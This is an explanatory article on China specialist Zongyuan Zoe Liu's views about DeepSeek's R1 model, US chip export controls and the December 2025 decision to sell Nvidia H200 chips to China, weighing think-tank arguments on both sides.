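# Zongyuan Zoe Liu on DeepSeek and US–China AI competition

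## DeepSeek's R1 and the argument over chips in January 2025

Zongyuan Zoe Liu is a China specialist and the Maurice R. Greenberg senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy think tank. She has a doctorate in international relations and specialises in state finance. Her CFR profile, *Zongyuan Zoe Liu*, lists sovereign wealth funds, global financial markets and the supply chains of critical minerals among her subjects. Chips connect AI to this field, because Washington and Beijing now treat them as part of their economic contest. *China's Long Economic War* (Liu, 2025) opens with an example from December 2024, when the Biden administration put new limits on chip exports and Beijing immediately banned exports of several metals to the United States.

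A month later the chip limits became front-page news. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model, which came close to the best American systems, apparently at a small fraction of their cost. Within days people in Washington were arguing over whether the limits had failed. Liu later joined the same debate, arguing against selling China a stronger chip, Nvidia's H200.

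### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a large language model, which is a network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in written steps before it answers. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can run them by downloading their parameters, the numbers that determine how a network behaves.

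V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any given token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, the network contains many small sub-networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, so training V3 takes roughly as much computing as training an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours to train as V3. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is also about 11 times as many as V3 uses. The match is partly luck, since the two companies used different chips and number formats, but it suggests that most of the saving came from using only a small part of the network for each token.

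In this design, the experts sit on different chips, so data constantly has to travel between them. That was a problem for DeepSeek because its Nvidia H800 chips had slower links than the version Nvidia sold elsewhere. DeepSeek's engineers used low-level code to control the traffic directly and schedule it to overlap with computation, so that the processors spent less time waiting. They also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of the usual 16-bit ones.

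For R1 the company turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt is scored, and the model's parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe doing this with problems that a simple program can mark. On a maths question, the program compares the final answer with the correct one and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. On a programming question, it runs the code against test cases. The model also earns a reward for keeping to the required format, but its reasoning is not scored.

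The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm scores each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the format reward is ignored, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training shifts the model towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the question gives no training signal, so the problems have to be hard but still solvable for the model. Comparing answers within a group also takes less computing power than the older standard method, which needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict rewards.

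DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning with no human examples of reasoning. During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, but they were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the team therefore added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then about 800,000 more training samples and another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. Guo and colleagues concede that R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering, where checking an answer takes too long for large-scale reinforcement learning.

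### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous cost figure of $5.576 million is for V3. Its training took 2.788 million H800 hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* recalculates most of that sum from the hardware. DeepSeek had a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours, to process each trillion tokens of text. Training on all 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took a little under two months and 2.66 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.3 million. Later stages of training account for the rest. All the inputs come from DeepSeek, so the calculation confirms that the company's account is consistent, but not that it is true. Still, the figures don't look unusual for a model with 37 billion active parameters.

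DeepSeek said at the time that the $5.6 million figure did not cover everything. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes the company's caveat that the sum excludes "prior research and ablation experiments" (test runs that remove or change one component to see its effect). The figure therefore omits failed runs. It also omits salaries, and it omits the price of the chips because the $2 rate is a notional rent. heise online's *DeepSeek*, drawing on the analysts at SemiAnalysis, judged that $5.6 million was probably a small part of the total bill. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that estimates for V3 as a whole run from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

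The $294,000 in that headline is a separate figure, which DeepSeek did not make public until September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, and spent another 5,000 chip-hours making training samples. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, again at $2 each. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this was on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. Turning V3 into a rival to o1 therefore accounted for about a twentieth of the combined cost of the final runs.

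The fair comparison for DeepSeek's $5.6 million is the cost of another company's final training run, which Scientific American puts at tens of millions of dollars for rival models. DeepSeek's run therefore cost perhaps a tenth as much. That is impressive, but the gap is far smaller than a comparison with an American company's multibillion-dollar data centres suggests, because those serve many runs and many customers.

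### The chip rules and the fall of 27 January

DeepSeek was using H800s because of US export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links between chips and so fell within the limits. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim write in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that the H800 otherwise matched the H100, and that the department realised its mistake within a month. The department did not ban the H800 until October 2023. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, which had less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance but had fast memory, which matters a good deal for running a trained model.

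The Decoder reports that Nvidia confirmed DeepSeek received its H800 chips before the export ban on them took effect. DeepSeek also owned a cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, from before the first controls. US officials suspected that it held banned H100s too. According to the published account of V3, 2,048 legally bought H800s were enough to train the model.

The Nasdaq index dropped by more than 3% on Monday 27 January, John Villasenor reported in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). V3 and its cost figure had already been public for a month, and R1 for a week. Investors may have noticed because DeepSeek's chatbot had by then overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. They worried that cheap models could threaten the dominance of Nvidia and other leaders, according to CTV News' later *China's DeepSeek says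 its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Prices partly recovered within the week, CFR's president, Michael Froman, wrote in *DeepSeek* (2025).

The worry that chip sales would fall assumes that customers would be content with the same level of performance if it took a tenth of the chips. If they would rather spend the same money on a much better model, sales hold up or even rise. The argument over export controls relied on the same assumption.

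### Did the controls backfire?

Villasenor argued in the Brookings commentary that the export controls might have sped up the progress they were supposed to slow. Companies that can buy as much computing power as they like feel little pressure to use it well, he wrote, while engineers in China, who cannot get the best chips in such quantities, work on methods that need fewer of them. Chinese companies could also get around the controls by buying chips on the black market or renting computing power in other countries. Villasenor considered it inevitable that China would make leading chips of its own, and it would then have both the hardware and the more efficient methods. He wanted the United States to stay ahead by investing at home and regulating lightly. One part of his argument depended on DeepSeek's claims about its costs being accurate.

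Lin and Heim challenged this line of argument a week later, though without naming Villasenor. In their RAND commentary, they first argue that efficiency improves with or without scarcity. Over 12 years, better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given performance roughly every eight months, while hardware performance per dollar has doubled every two years. V3, which Lin and Heim describe as a GPT-4-level model, came out 21 months after GPT-4. As a rough estimate, the two trends together would cut costs by a factor of about 11 in that time, so a training run that cost $60 million in March 2023 should have cost a little over $5 million by December 2024. By that measure, DeepSeek was a very good laboratory progressing at roughly the expected rate.

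Their second answer is that methods for saving computing power most help those who already have the most of it. DeepSeek published its techniques, so an American company with hundreds of thousands of leading chips can apply them to a far larger training run, and may already have found similar ones without publishing them. Research also requires chips, because a laboratory tries many methods before one works, and reasoning models need more computing power each time someone uses them because they write so much before answering. Lin and Heim also point to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who named "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint. They conclude that Washington should tighten the rules, beginning with the H20.

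Among V3's efficiency measures, the code that manages traffic between chips is the clearest response to the export controls, since DeepSeek would have needed it much less with faster links. The other measures are harder to credit to the controls, because a mixture of experts, 8-bit arithmetic and rewards for checkable answers are useful to a laboratory with any number of chips, and American companies had good reason to want them too. A shortage may have made DeepSeek pursue them harder, but the rough arithmetic on Llama suggests that most of the savings came from leaving experts idle, and slow links make that design harder to train.

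RAND's case also has a weak point. Lin and Heim object that if less computing power really produced better innovation, poorly equipped startups would be leading the field. But Villasenor claimed only that scarcity pushes engineers towards efficiency, which their objection does not address. DeepSeek's own researchers do support RAND's broader point that computing power matters. Guo and colleagues write that drawing reasoning out of a base model takes hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and "sufficient computational resources".

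RAND's reading therefore fits the evidence of early 2025 better, with one large reservation. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were nearly as good as the best, which it bought before the rules restricted them. Its success therefore did not test effective controls or show how a Chinese laboratory would do with only H20s.

Several CFR fellows, whose short comments Froman published on 31 January, were divided along similar lines. Sebastian Elbaum, a technologist, gave an explanation close to Villasenor's, that lack of access to the most powerful Nvidia hardware had led DeepSeek's engineers to "a series of clever optimizations". Rush Doshi, who works on China strategy, divided the debate between "downplayers", who suspected a hidden supply of chips and expected computing power to matter more in future, and "hypers", who thought the controls were a mistake and that DeepSeek had got round them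 by invention or purchase, probably both. Doshi thought it too early to loosen the controls and said the facts might yet favour tightening them. Michael Horowitz wrote that export controls "generally just buy you time" to extend a lead through investment.

Liu is not among the contributors, so their views cannot be taken as hers. The Council on Foreign Relations does credit her, Horowitz and Chris McGuire with a brief of 9 December 2025 on the export of H200 chips to China.

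## Liu on Chinese talent, capital and self-reliance

In 2025, Liu did not mention DeepSeek in her Bluesky posts or in her July and December essays on Chinese strategy, and no comment by her on R1 from that year has surfaced. Two days after the market fall, she published a *Foreign Policy* column, *Can Trump Strike a Grand Deal With Beijing?* (2025), on the prospects for a bargain between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. She came closest to the subject that December, when she wrote in *China's Long Economic War* that China's AI companies had shown they could "keep abreast of their American counterparts". She did not name any of them, though DeepSeek is the obvious example.

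Liu attributes China's technological strength to its vast supply of engineers, a state that can steer money towards its priorities, and foreign pressure that pushes the country to make more for itself. DeepSeek is a good test of this general account because other researchers have traced where its staff trained and who paid for its chips.

### Why Beijing thinks it is winning

The title of Liu's July 2025 commentary, *China is winning Trump's trade war*, is bolder than its text supports. She describes how China's leaders see the contest. In *Understanding Chinese Power* (2026), an episode of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) podcast Pekingology, she said that all the talk of China winning had made her wonder whether it really was.

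Liu says China has been preparing since the first trade war began in 2018 by rerouting exports, building hedges against the dollar system and investing in domestic technology. It also learned to retaliate. When it restricted exports of rare-earth minerals in April 2025, American manufacturers scrambled for supplies and overpaid. Liu accepts that the tariffs hurt China and may eliminate jobs in industries such as clothing, but notes that the Communist Party survived more than 76 million layoffs between 1992 and 2002.

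Liu thinks American pressure has strengthened China's technology effort. Chinese companies now rate their chances of buying advanced American products as close to zero, so they plan to do without them. The crackdown on the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE "turbocharged China's tech ambitions", and each new restriction makes it easier for the Party to rally the public against foreign humiliation. China also has an economic motive. Its households spend little, and its leaders, many of them trained engineers, hope that AI in factories will prevent a slump in productivity. Liu calls this a high-stakes bet that China could still lose. Her *China Can Fight a Trade War* (October 2025) says the real test is whether Beijing can reform its model of growth.

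Liu dates the bet to 2018, which is too late for chips. Beijing launched its "Big Fund" for the chip industry in 2014, according to MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. The first phase, which ran until 2019, included 139 billion yuan (about $20 billion). Liu herself says on the podcast that Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from before the trade war, triggered the American response. Beijing therefore wanted its own chips before Trump put any pressure on it. American restrictions may well have sped up the work, but lifting them would probably not end it.

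### A banker's measures of power

*China's Long Economic War* treats the trade war as one part of a contest that could last for decades. Beijing's short-term aim, Liu writes, is to win concessions on advanced technology to speed up chipmaking at home and import less. Over the medium term it wants more technological skill, a wider range of export markets and a larger share of the most valuable stages of production. Its long-term aim is a system of trade and finance strong enough to make unilateral US sanctions ineffective.

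By early 2026, Beijing was making it harder for Chinese companies to buy some American chips just as Washington was loosening its own limits, which seemed at odds with China's short-term aim. The podcast's host, Henrietta Levin, asked Liu whether China had already got what it wanted. Liu thought the restrictions showed that it hadn't. She said Beijing was using a "man-made" scarcity to force companies to invest in domestic chips and make do with hardware two or three generations behind. If China were self-sufficient, she argued, it wouldn't need to do this, just as it doesn't need to restrict electric cars. She couldn't say when China would reach self-sufficiency, and she expected Beijing to keep its targets vague because it had seen the reaction Made in China 2025 provoked.

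This is close to Villasenor's argument about scarcity, except that here Beijing causes the shortage deliberately. Liu describes Beijing's reasoning but doesn't say the policy will work. DeepSeek provides only modest support for that reasoning, because most of V3's savings did not depend on a chip shortage. One advantage over a shortage imposed by Washington is that Beijing can relax its own restrictions if domestic chips aren't good enough.

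Liu judges how far China has come by the "four Cs" that banks use to assess borrowers: capacity, capital, character and collateral. She chose this method because it accounts for how a gain in one area can cause a loss in another, which side-by-side comparisons of armies and economies miss, and because bankers routinely deal with uncertainty.

Capacity is the size of a country's population and resources. China's low-paid migrant workforce grew from roughly 30 million in 1989 to nearly 300 million in 2024 and made the country an industrial power. Liu says the Party is betting that engineers and scientists can now make China a technological power too. China almost matches American spending on research, and its researchers publish more papers in elite journals. It produces about 3.6 million graduates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, more than four times the American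 total. But Chinese factories make far more than Chinese households buy. The average family would have to consume 70% more for household spending to take the same share of the economy as in the United States. Until then China needs foreign customers, and their governments push back more as its exports grow.

Capital here means money that a government can use to shape events abroad. China has over $3.3 trillion in foreign exchange reserves, and the Party's hold on the financial system lets it invest state funds unusually quickly. Liu thinks China's financial power is weaker than this suggests. The renminbi accounts for only 2% of the world's reserves, partly because investors fear that capital controls would trap their money in a crisis. China's ageing population will also need some of the money that now goes overseas. Xi's government hopes that new technology will make up for these pressures,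 which is largely why AI matters in the essay.

Character is how a country uses its capacity and capital. Liu thinks China defines itself mainly by what it is not (Western, liberal or subordinate), which wins it sympathy but not much loyalty. She replaces collateral with credibility, since a borrower the bank trusts may not need to pledge anything. She rates credibility as China's weakest measure, although she considers some of the suspicion unfair. For instance, researchers have found little evidence that Beijing deliberately lures poor countries into debt to seize their assets.

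Liu gives no rule for weighing the four measures against each other, so her assessment doesn't end in a verdict, as a bank's ends in a decision to lend or not. When Levin asked her for the overall result, Liu answered that China had certainly built industrial power and was weakest in soft power, but that the overall balance was hard to quantify. The method is useful for spotting the drawbacks of a strength, such as the backlash against cheap exports. It can't show whether DeepSeek is catching up with OpenAI, and Liu doesn't offer it for that purpose. She writes that the contest will be decided by more than the best AI models.

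Liu thinks the United States used to lead in character and credibility but has lost ground through its treatment of allies and its economic coercion. She argues that punishing Beijing is unlikely to succeed and that the Trump administration's pressure has only made it more determined. She wants Washington to restore its credibility abroad and present Beijing with "dilemmas rather than ultimatums". The best outcome she can see is a "stabilized confrontation", in which the two countries compete over technology, trade and influence but keep the rivalry away from their armed forces. She does not explain in the essay what a dilemma over AI chips would look like, although the CFR brief on the H200 had come out only a week earlier.

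### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

The best evidence on talent is a 2025 study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, from the Hoover Institution and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Its researchers examined the education, careers and international moves of 211 of the 223 people credited as authors on five DeepSeek papers. According to the Stanford institute's policy brief, nearly all had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left the country for study or work. Nearly a quarter, or about 50 people, had some experience in the United States, and most of those had returned to China.

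The 12 missing authors are too few to change this picture much. The study is limited more by covering only authors, not the whole staff, and by counting someone who designed a method the same as someone who helped test it. If the 50 with American experience did an outsized share of the important work, the totals would not reflect it. The researchers conclude that export controls and spending on computing cannot fully address the challenge that talent poses to American leadership. That is plausible, but career records from one successful laboratory are not enough to determine how much of its success came from its people rather than its chips.

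The study fits Liu's claim that China can draw on a deep supply of its own scientists, but it fits less well with her view that China depends on the United States for talent. On the podcast she described Chinese scientists who had spent decades in American laboratories before going home, and asked how anyone could call their work Chinese self-sufficiency. In the essay she calls the United States an "indispensable source of talent" even in industries where China leads. Some of DeepSeek's authors match her description of returning scientists, but most never left China. The company depended on the United States mostly for its Nvidia chips.

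The 3.6 million graduates a year don't explain much by themselves either. DeepSeek needed a couple of hundred very good researchers, and every large Chinese technology company could recruit from the same pool. Liang's choices made a difference. The newsletter ChinaTalk, which translated his July 2024 interview with the Chinese journalist Lily Yu, credited him with using young domestic talent far better than laboratories that had spent heavily on returnees. Liang also wanted to do original research, while other Chinese companies settled for copying and commercialising.

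DeepSeek's success has since made hiring easier. TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology site, reported that a recruitment notice of 25 June 2026 quickly drew more than 10,000 CVs. The company now also hires experienced people from international firms. Chow (2026) reported in *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* that in May 2026 the company recruited a former engineer from the trading firm Jane Street. The engineer joined a team that builds harnesses, the software that lets a model carry out tasks by itself as an agent.

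### Who paid for DeepSeek

DeepSeek's early money came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang co-founded. High-Flyer uses deep learning, the family of methods behind language models, to help it trade. It therefore already had suitable chips and staff, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains. High-Flyer also bought the 10,000 A100s before the US controls.

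Liu's best-known work, the book *Sovereign Funds* (2023), describes how the Communist Party pays for its ambitions. She returns to the subject in the December essay, where she writes that China uses its foreign exchange through "sovereign leveraged funds". These state vehicles finance industrial policy and help Chinese companies buy strategic businesses abroad. They also invest alongside foreign institutions, which makes Chinese money less politically contentious. DeepSeek differs from this system of state money following Party goals, because a private trader set its goal and his own firm paid for it.

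Beijing does not seem to have been paying much attention to DeepSeek. Oxford Analytica, a consultancy, judged that the company was relatively new to Chinese policymakers too. Liang had little public profile until January 2025, after V3's release, when Premier Li Qiang invited him to speak at a closed-door meeting with eight other prominent figures.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the state played a larger role. In its account, DeepSeek grew out of a political and financial system that Beijing had spent a decade building with public money, policy incentives and partnerships between government and business. This is persuasive about talent, since the state runs the universities where most of DeepSeek's researchers are likely to have studied. It doesn't explain why a hedge fund's offshoot, founded only in 2023, did so well when better-connected companies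 had the same system behind them. MERICS offers a way to reconcile the two views. It treats AI as a stack of layers, with chips at the bottom, and finds that the government's role differs considerably between them. Liu's account of state capital fits chipmaking, where the Big Fund has been investing since 2014, much better than it fits DeepSeek's early models.

### The outside money of 2026

In 2026 DeepSeek turned to outside investors. Jiang (2026) reported in June, in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that Liang led the funding round himself and so kept control. In May, Liang had repeatedly told investors that he remained committed to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Jiang's coverage links the story to Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the internet companies JD.com and NetEase. They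 were probably among the backers, though that is an inference.

By late August DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion for research and computing infrastructure at a valuation of $74 billion, and aiming to list its shares in Shanghai in 2027, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Song Tae-seop (2026) relayed for the Korean site Wikitree. New investors would get about a tenth of the company, so Liang could probably raise the whole sum and stay in charge.

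The amount is more than a third of what the Big Fund's first phase provided for China's entire chip industry, and about 1,300 times the $5.6 million figure for V3's final training run. A rich hedge fund could pay for DeepSeek's early research on its own, but at this scale the company needs China's wider capital markets, where the state has far more influence.

It is not clear whether any state fund has invested in DeepSeek. Even if none has, a Shanghai listing would need approval from Chinese regulators, which would give Beijing a say in the company's plans. Liu writes that Beijing has an "unhelpful tendency to blur boundaries between state and commercial actors", and she counts this among the reasons other countries distrust Chinese investment. Foreign governments may suspect a hidden state role in a private company such as DeepSeek whoever its shareholders are, and that distrust could hurt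 the company.

Private investors are also funding Beijing's goals without a state fund directing them. Song reports that Liang's hedge fund has bet on the share offerings of memory-chip maker CXMT and robot maker Unitree. China needs companies like these to become self-reliant, and a trader can back them just because he expects a profit.

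## Liu's case against selling H200 chips to China, December 2025

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Kapoor (2025) reported in *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China* that the government would collect its share as an import tax. The chips would travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review and then on to China. AMD and Intel would get the same terms. The offer excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the upcoming Rubin generation.

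Trump had made a smaller deal that July, allowing sales of the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* called the new decision the "latest pendulum swing" in American policy.

The next day, Horowitz, McGuire and Liu (2025) each wrote a critical response for CFR in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*. Horowitz and McGuire both cite Liang Wenfeng's complaint that DeepSeek is short of chips. Liu doesn't mention DeepSeek or any other AI laboratory. She writes mainly about what Beijing will conclude from the sale.

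### From Huawei and ZTE to the H200

Liu begins with Trump's first term, when Congress started in 2017 to limit the use of Huawei and ZTE equipment in critical defence infrastructure. In April 2018 the government banned nearly all exports of American components to ZTE, which crippled the company. A few months later a defence law barred federal agencies from buying anything that used either company's components. Liu describes these measures as an attempt to slow China's technological progress, and says the H200 decision undoes this effort, which Trump himself began.

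But two of the three measures limited what the American government could buy, and the H200 decision doesn't change them. The controls on AI chips came later, under Biden. The ban on exports to ZTE is the closest precedent, and Trump lifted it after about three months. The Commerce Department (2018) announced the end of the ban after ZTE had paid a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow. Beijing had made lifting the ban a key demand, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

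Liu does not mention this episode, although it would have supported her argument. It suggests that Beijing had seen Washington bargain away a technology restriction seven years before the H200 debate.

### What Beijing learns when controls come and go

Liu's first argument against the sale is that imposing controls and then relaxing them hurts the United States at both steps. When Washington imposes a restriction, China works harder to make its own technology, develops its own export controls and learns where the American economy is vulnerable. When Washington relaxes the restriction "under pressure or for expedience", China gets the chips and learns that Washington will back down, so the next restriction gives Washington less leverage.

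There is good evidence that the controls encouraged self-reliance. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that they clearly accelerated a much older campaign for it. One reason, according to an article in the policy journal American Affairs, is that Chinese chip factories, which have to compete with the best in the world, would have remained reluctant to use inferior Chinese tools without the controls. The controls therefore gave Chinese toolmakers more willing customers. NPR (2025) puts the Chinese government's spending on the effort at more than $200 billion.

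Washington had also backed down several times in 2025. It imposed controls on chip-design software and lifted them within a month, which the Taipei Times (2025) took as a sign that they were leverage in trade talks. Rush Doshi described a similar pattern with tariffs in CFR's *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, a press briefing the day after the H200 announcement. Trump raised tariffs to about 140%, China restricted rare earths, and Trump retreated. China applied the same pressure before the two leaders met in South Korea that autumn.

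The H200 decision fits less well because, according to Doshi, China hadn't asked for the chip and gave nothing in return. Trump and Xi had settled their trade truce weeks earlier. Doshi attributed the decision largely to lobbying. But Beijing had blocked imports of the H20, and Washington then offered a much better chip. Doshi thought China had got it through "the power of no". If so, Beijing learned that it could gain by refusing Washington's offers, without making any threat.

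Backing down may also lose Washington the help of its allies, a problem Liu doesn't discuss. McGuire told the briefing that allied governments used to ask why they should stop selling chipmaking machines to China if China could buy the finished chips from America. Washington restricted its own chips in October 2022, and the allied agreements followed. Selling the H200 gives the allies good reason to ask that question again.

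One could argue against Liu that Washington gains leverage from sales it can stop. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) points out that officials can limit the number of chips in each licence, delay approvals until Beijing cooperates on something else, and revoke a licence at any time. Washington gains this leverage only if China comes to depend on the chips, and people in China have noticed the risk. Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy* quotes a Chinese commentator who objected that Washington can "approve sales today and ban them again tomorrow".

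### Buying in order to build

Liu's second argument is that Beijing wants to stop needing American chips as soon as possible and will use the ones it buys to get there. She writes that it "buys today to learn today, with the intention to build tomorrow". She is responding to the hope that sales will keep China dependent on American technology.

Liu doesn't say what the buyers would learn. If she means how to design and make chips, the sale adds little. For *How Chinese are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* (2025), Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers and found that H200s were already reaching China through the grey market. Any Chinese engineer who needed to take one apart could probably get one. Huawei's main problem is manufacturing, because its Chinese suppliers can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and owning an H200 doesn't solve that.

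The argument is much stronger if she means that Chinese laboratories would learn to build better AI models. These laboratories need large numbers of chips for experiments and training runs, and legal sales could supply far more than the grey market does.

Liu's last argument is about trust. She describes a bitter, long-term competition of export controls, bans and retaliation, in which even a truce would not end the rivalry. This removes one possible benefit of selling the chips, that it might improve relations, but doesn't show that selling them does any harm. Doshi thought Trump was hoping for some improvement like this, because Trump's instinct is to look for stability with other great powers. A week later, in *China's Long Economic War*, Liu hoped for a "stabilized confrontation", but she hasn't explained whether chip sales could contribute to one.

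### Would steady controls have worked?

Liu's arguments are hard to turn into a policy. Her claim that controls drove China towards self-reliance sounds like a reason not to impose them, but she also says that relaxing them gives China "a powerful opening", which sounds like a reason to keep them. She concludes that the United States cannot stop China's pursuit of self-sufficiency, so it is unclear how much either choice matters in the long run.

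The claims are compatible because China can be trying harder than ever to make its own chips and still be years from succeeding, and American chips would help it in the meantime. Steady controls would have kept the H200 out of legal trade and avoided teaching Beijing that Washington backs down. They would also have encouraged self-reliance, perhaps more strongly, since Chinese companies would have had no prospect of relief. Liu criticises the swing between the two policies but doesn't compare them, so the brief leaves open whether steady controls would have worked.

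Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, allows a rough comparison, although it looks at choices from that point on. In its permissive scenario, Chinese companies rent American computing power through US cloud providers. In its firm scenario, Washington enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws licences for the H200. The research firm estimates how many times more computing power the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese companies can use:

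| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 5 times | 3 times |
| Firm | 17 times | 5 times |

Firm controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns. But if Liu is right that controls speed up Chinese production, the policy also affects which column applies. If firm controls made production grow quickly and permissive ones kept it slow, the American lead in 2030 would be five times under either policy. Firm controls would still give a wider lead earlier, about 12 times in 2027 compared with 7 under permissive ones.

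So on Liu's assumptions, time was the main benefit steady controls could have offered. Wessner (2026) similarly argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. He wants Washington to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation.

### McGuire and Horowitz on the value of delay

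McGuire thinks the delay is valuable because chips are the one input to AI in which China lags. He writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He rates China's talent more highly than Liu does; she thinks China still depends on American universities and laboratories.

He estimates that three million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add in 2026. This rests on assumptions McGuire sets out in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, where Huawei might make one million AI chips that year, or two million on a very generous estimate. Phillips-Robins rates the H200 about 30% above Huawei's best chip, so three million of them would equal about 3.9 million of Huawei's. With the generous two million, that makes 5.9 million, almost three times Huawei's output alone. The true multiple is somewhat higher, because McGuire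 expects half of Huawei's chips that year to be a weaker model. If Huawei makes only one million, the total is about five times its output.

The three million figure is the least certain. McGuire calls it possible, and broadly in line with the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the controls. Phillips-Robins argued that the effect would depend on how many chips Washington approved, and that many of the first few hundred thousand would only replace chips that Chinese developers were already smuggling or using remotely. The January 2026 rule would allow about 890,000, according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. By the same arithmetic, that would slightly more than double the supply if Huawei made a million chips.

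Liu's warning that China could compete "on nearly equal footing" also depends on how many chips China buys. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that China would buy more than two million in a year if there were no limit. The American advantage in installed computing power would then fall from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times, and only the low end of that range is close to equal.

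McGuire and Liu also differ over what the controls had achieved by December 2025. McGuire thinks they were working because Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, the chips Huawei planned for 2026 were weaker than its current best, and Huawei didn't expect to beat the H200 until late 2027. Liu stresses Beijing's determination, while McGuire looks at what Chinese factories can produce. Both could be right for years, but McGuire's figures make a better case for keeping the controls than anything in Liu's part of the brief.

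Horowitz is more worried about the next few years. He writes that competition for AI markets will be a marathon, but military competition could peak sooner. Many American military leaders believe Xi wants China to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, although it is unclear whether he intends to invade. China's armed forces are also seeking Nvidia chips. Horowitz calls it "indisputable" that the sale helps a competitor in the short term.

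This reasoning holds even if China eventually becomes self-sufficient, because a delay could last through the most dangerous years. It is weaker for military projects, some of which may need so few chips that they could get them through the grey market. A ban is better at stopping China from building large data centres than at keeping individual chips from its army.

### The case for selling

ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, defends the decision in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*. It agrees with Liu that restrictions speed up China's progress in chips. When Nvidia can't sell there, Chinese chipmakers get its customers and their money, so the ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted". The Brookings commentary on DeepSeek had made a related case about efficient software in January 2025. ITIF concludes that Washington should allow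 the sales but drop the 25% fee, because American chipmakers need the revenue for research.

ITIF also argues that sales would keep Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's chips use a different platform, and moving software between the two causes costly delays, so a company that switches to Huawei may never switch back. ITIF sees the H200 as a chance for Washington to keep these companies on CUDA before they switch.

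Some of its other points are weaker. It says China has surplus computing capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the strong Chinese demand it reports for the H200. It also warns that Huawei can make up for inferior chips by linking thousands of them into one system. That is technically sound, but it depends on Huawei making enough chips. Even on McGuire's generous assumptions, Huawei would produce about 7 million from 2025 to 2027, compared with Nvidia's 21 million much more powerful ones.

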